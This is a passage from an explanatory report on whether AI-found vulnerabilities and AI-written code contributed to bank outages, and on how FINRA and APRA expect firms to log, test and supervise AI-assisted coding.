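The patching explanation is plausible because the number of repairs had grown quickly. According to a security company's count cited by Reuters, Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Such patches can change components that the rest of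 the system depends on.

Researchers knew of attacks on only 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%, according to figures in the same Reuters story. The other patches are still worth installing, because nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use, and some attacks go undetected. But a bank will therefore install many urgent patches for flaws that nobody would have exploited, and each patch could break something.

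A failure to record why systems were set up as they were may have contributed. The software executive Amit Shah told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. If an old program needs a particular setting and nobody wrote down why, an engineer can change the setting to close a security hole and find out about the program only when it stops working. Knight broke Power Peg in much the same way when it moved the counter. Hanna and Muldowney also suspect that companies have lost unwritten knowledge of their own systems by cutting staff and rushing work, but they give no evidence from the banks concerned.

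None of these accounts shows that AI-written code caused any of the outages. The reports about the banks mostly concern flaws that AI found and people patched in a hurry. When a model finds a flaw, an engineer at the bank or the software's maker may write the repair, with or without a model's help, and somebody else may install it. Moynihan's reported remark is more ambiguous, since "AI patching" could mean repairing what AI found or letting AI make the repairs. Even the second meaning would not show that a fault in generated code caused an outage.

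### Tracing a failure to generated code

Hanna and Muldowney think the public would be unlikely to find out if AI-written code had brought down a private company's systems. They argue that companies have invested heavily in AI and don't want to admit that it failed or that they need to rehire developers. This is a guess about motives, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's silence as evidence that AI-written code did or didn't cause a failure.

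Knowing that AI was involved in an incident, as in Amazon's outages and the incidents in Undo's survey, doesn't establish the cause either. A convincing post-mortem would have to identify the faulty line and show where it came from. If the $5,000 cap in the payment program caused a failure, an engineer might have asked for the cap, the model might have added it unasked, or a colleague might have inserted it during review. The change record that RTS 6 requires for trading software would name the people involved but wouldn't show which of these happened. An investigator would also need the engineer's request and the code the model returned.

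In *FINRA's GenAI*, the American brokers' regulator suggests that firms consider keeping such logs and recording which model version they used and when. The suggestion covers generative AI in general, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that FINRA's list of common uses at brokers includes writing code. Logs would make it much easier to tell whether a person or the model proposed the cap. If the model had added it, the investigator would know that no person had decided on $5,000, but still wouldn't know why the model produced that figure.

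FINRA warns that an agent's work over many steps can be hard to trace or explain. A coding agent might read twenty files, run several tests and rewrite the payment program three times before anyone reviews it. Even if a log records every step, the investigator may still have to work out which one led to the cap.

### What supervisors expect from banks now

FINRA's existing rules, including those on supervision and record-keeping, apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA hasn't created separate rules for generative AI, so a broker can't excuse a faulty program by saying a model wrote it.

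Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, has been more specific about generated code. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI. It reported in a letter to the industry that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development were straining the controls companies use to approve and release changes (APRA, 2026). APRA now expects "robust security testing across AI‑generated code", and wants companies to keep an inventory of their AI tools and involve people in high-risk decisions.

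Security testing is worthwhile, but it covers only some kinds of coding error. The payment cap isn't a security hole, and an attacker couldn't use it to steal anything. To find the error, a tester would have to compare the program with a written requirement stating what the bank had promised its customers.

APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and AI-assisted code generation. As a result, their checks often came after the AI was in use. This weakens rules that rely on records, because a bank's auditors are among the people meant to read the records.

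In the same letter, APRA told companies to patch vulnerabilities promptly, since attackers with AI can move faster. The November outages in the United States suggest how hard it is to patch quickly and still test thoroughly. A bank can install a patch on a few servers first, watch what happens, and keep a tested way to undo it. Knight also installed its new code in stages, but its staff didn't check that every server had received it, and undoing the change started the old code on seven more servers.
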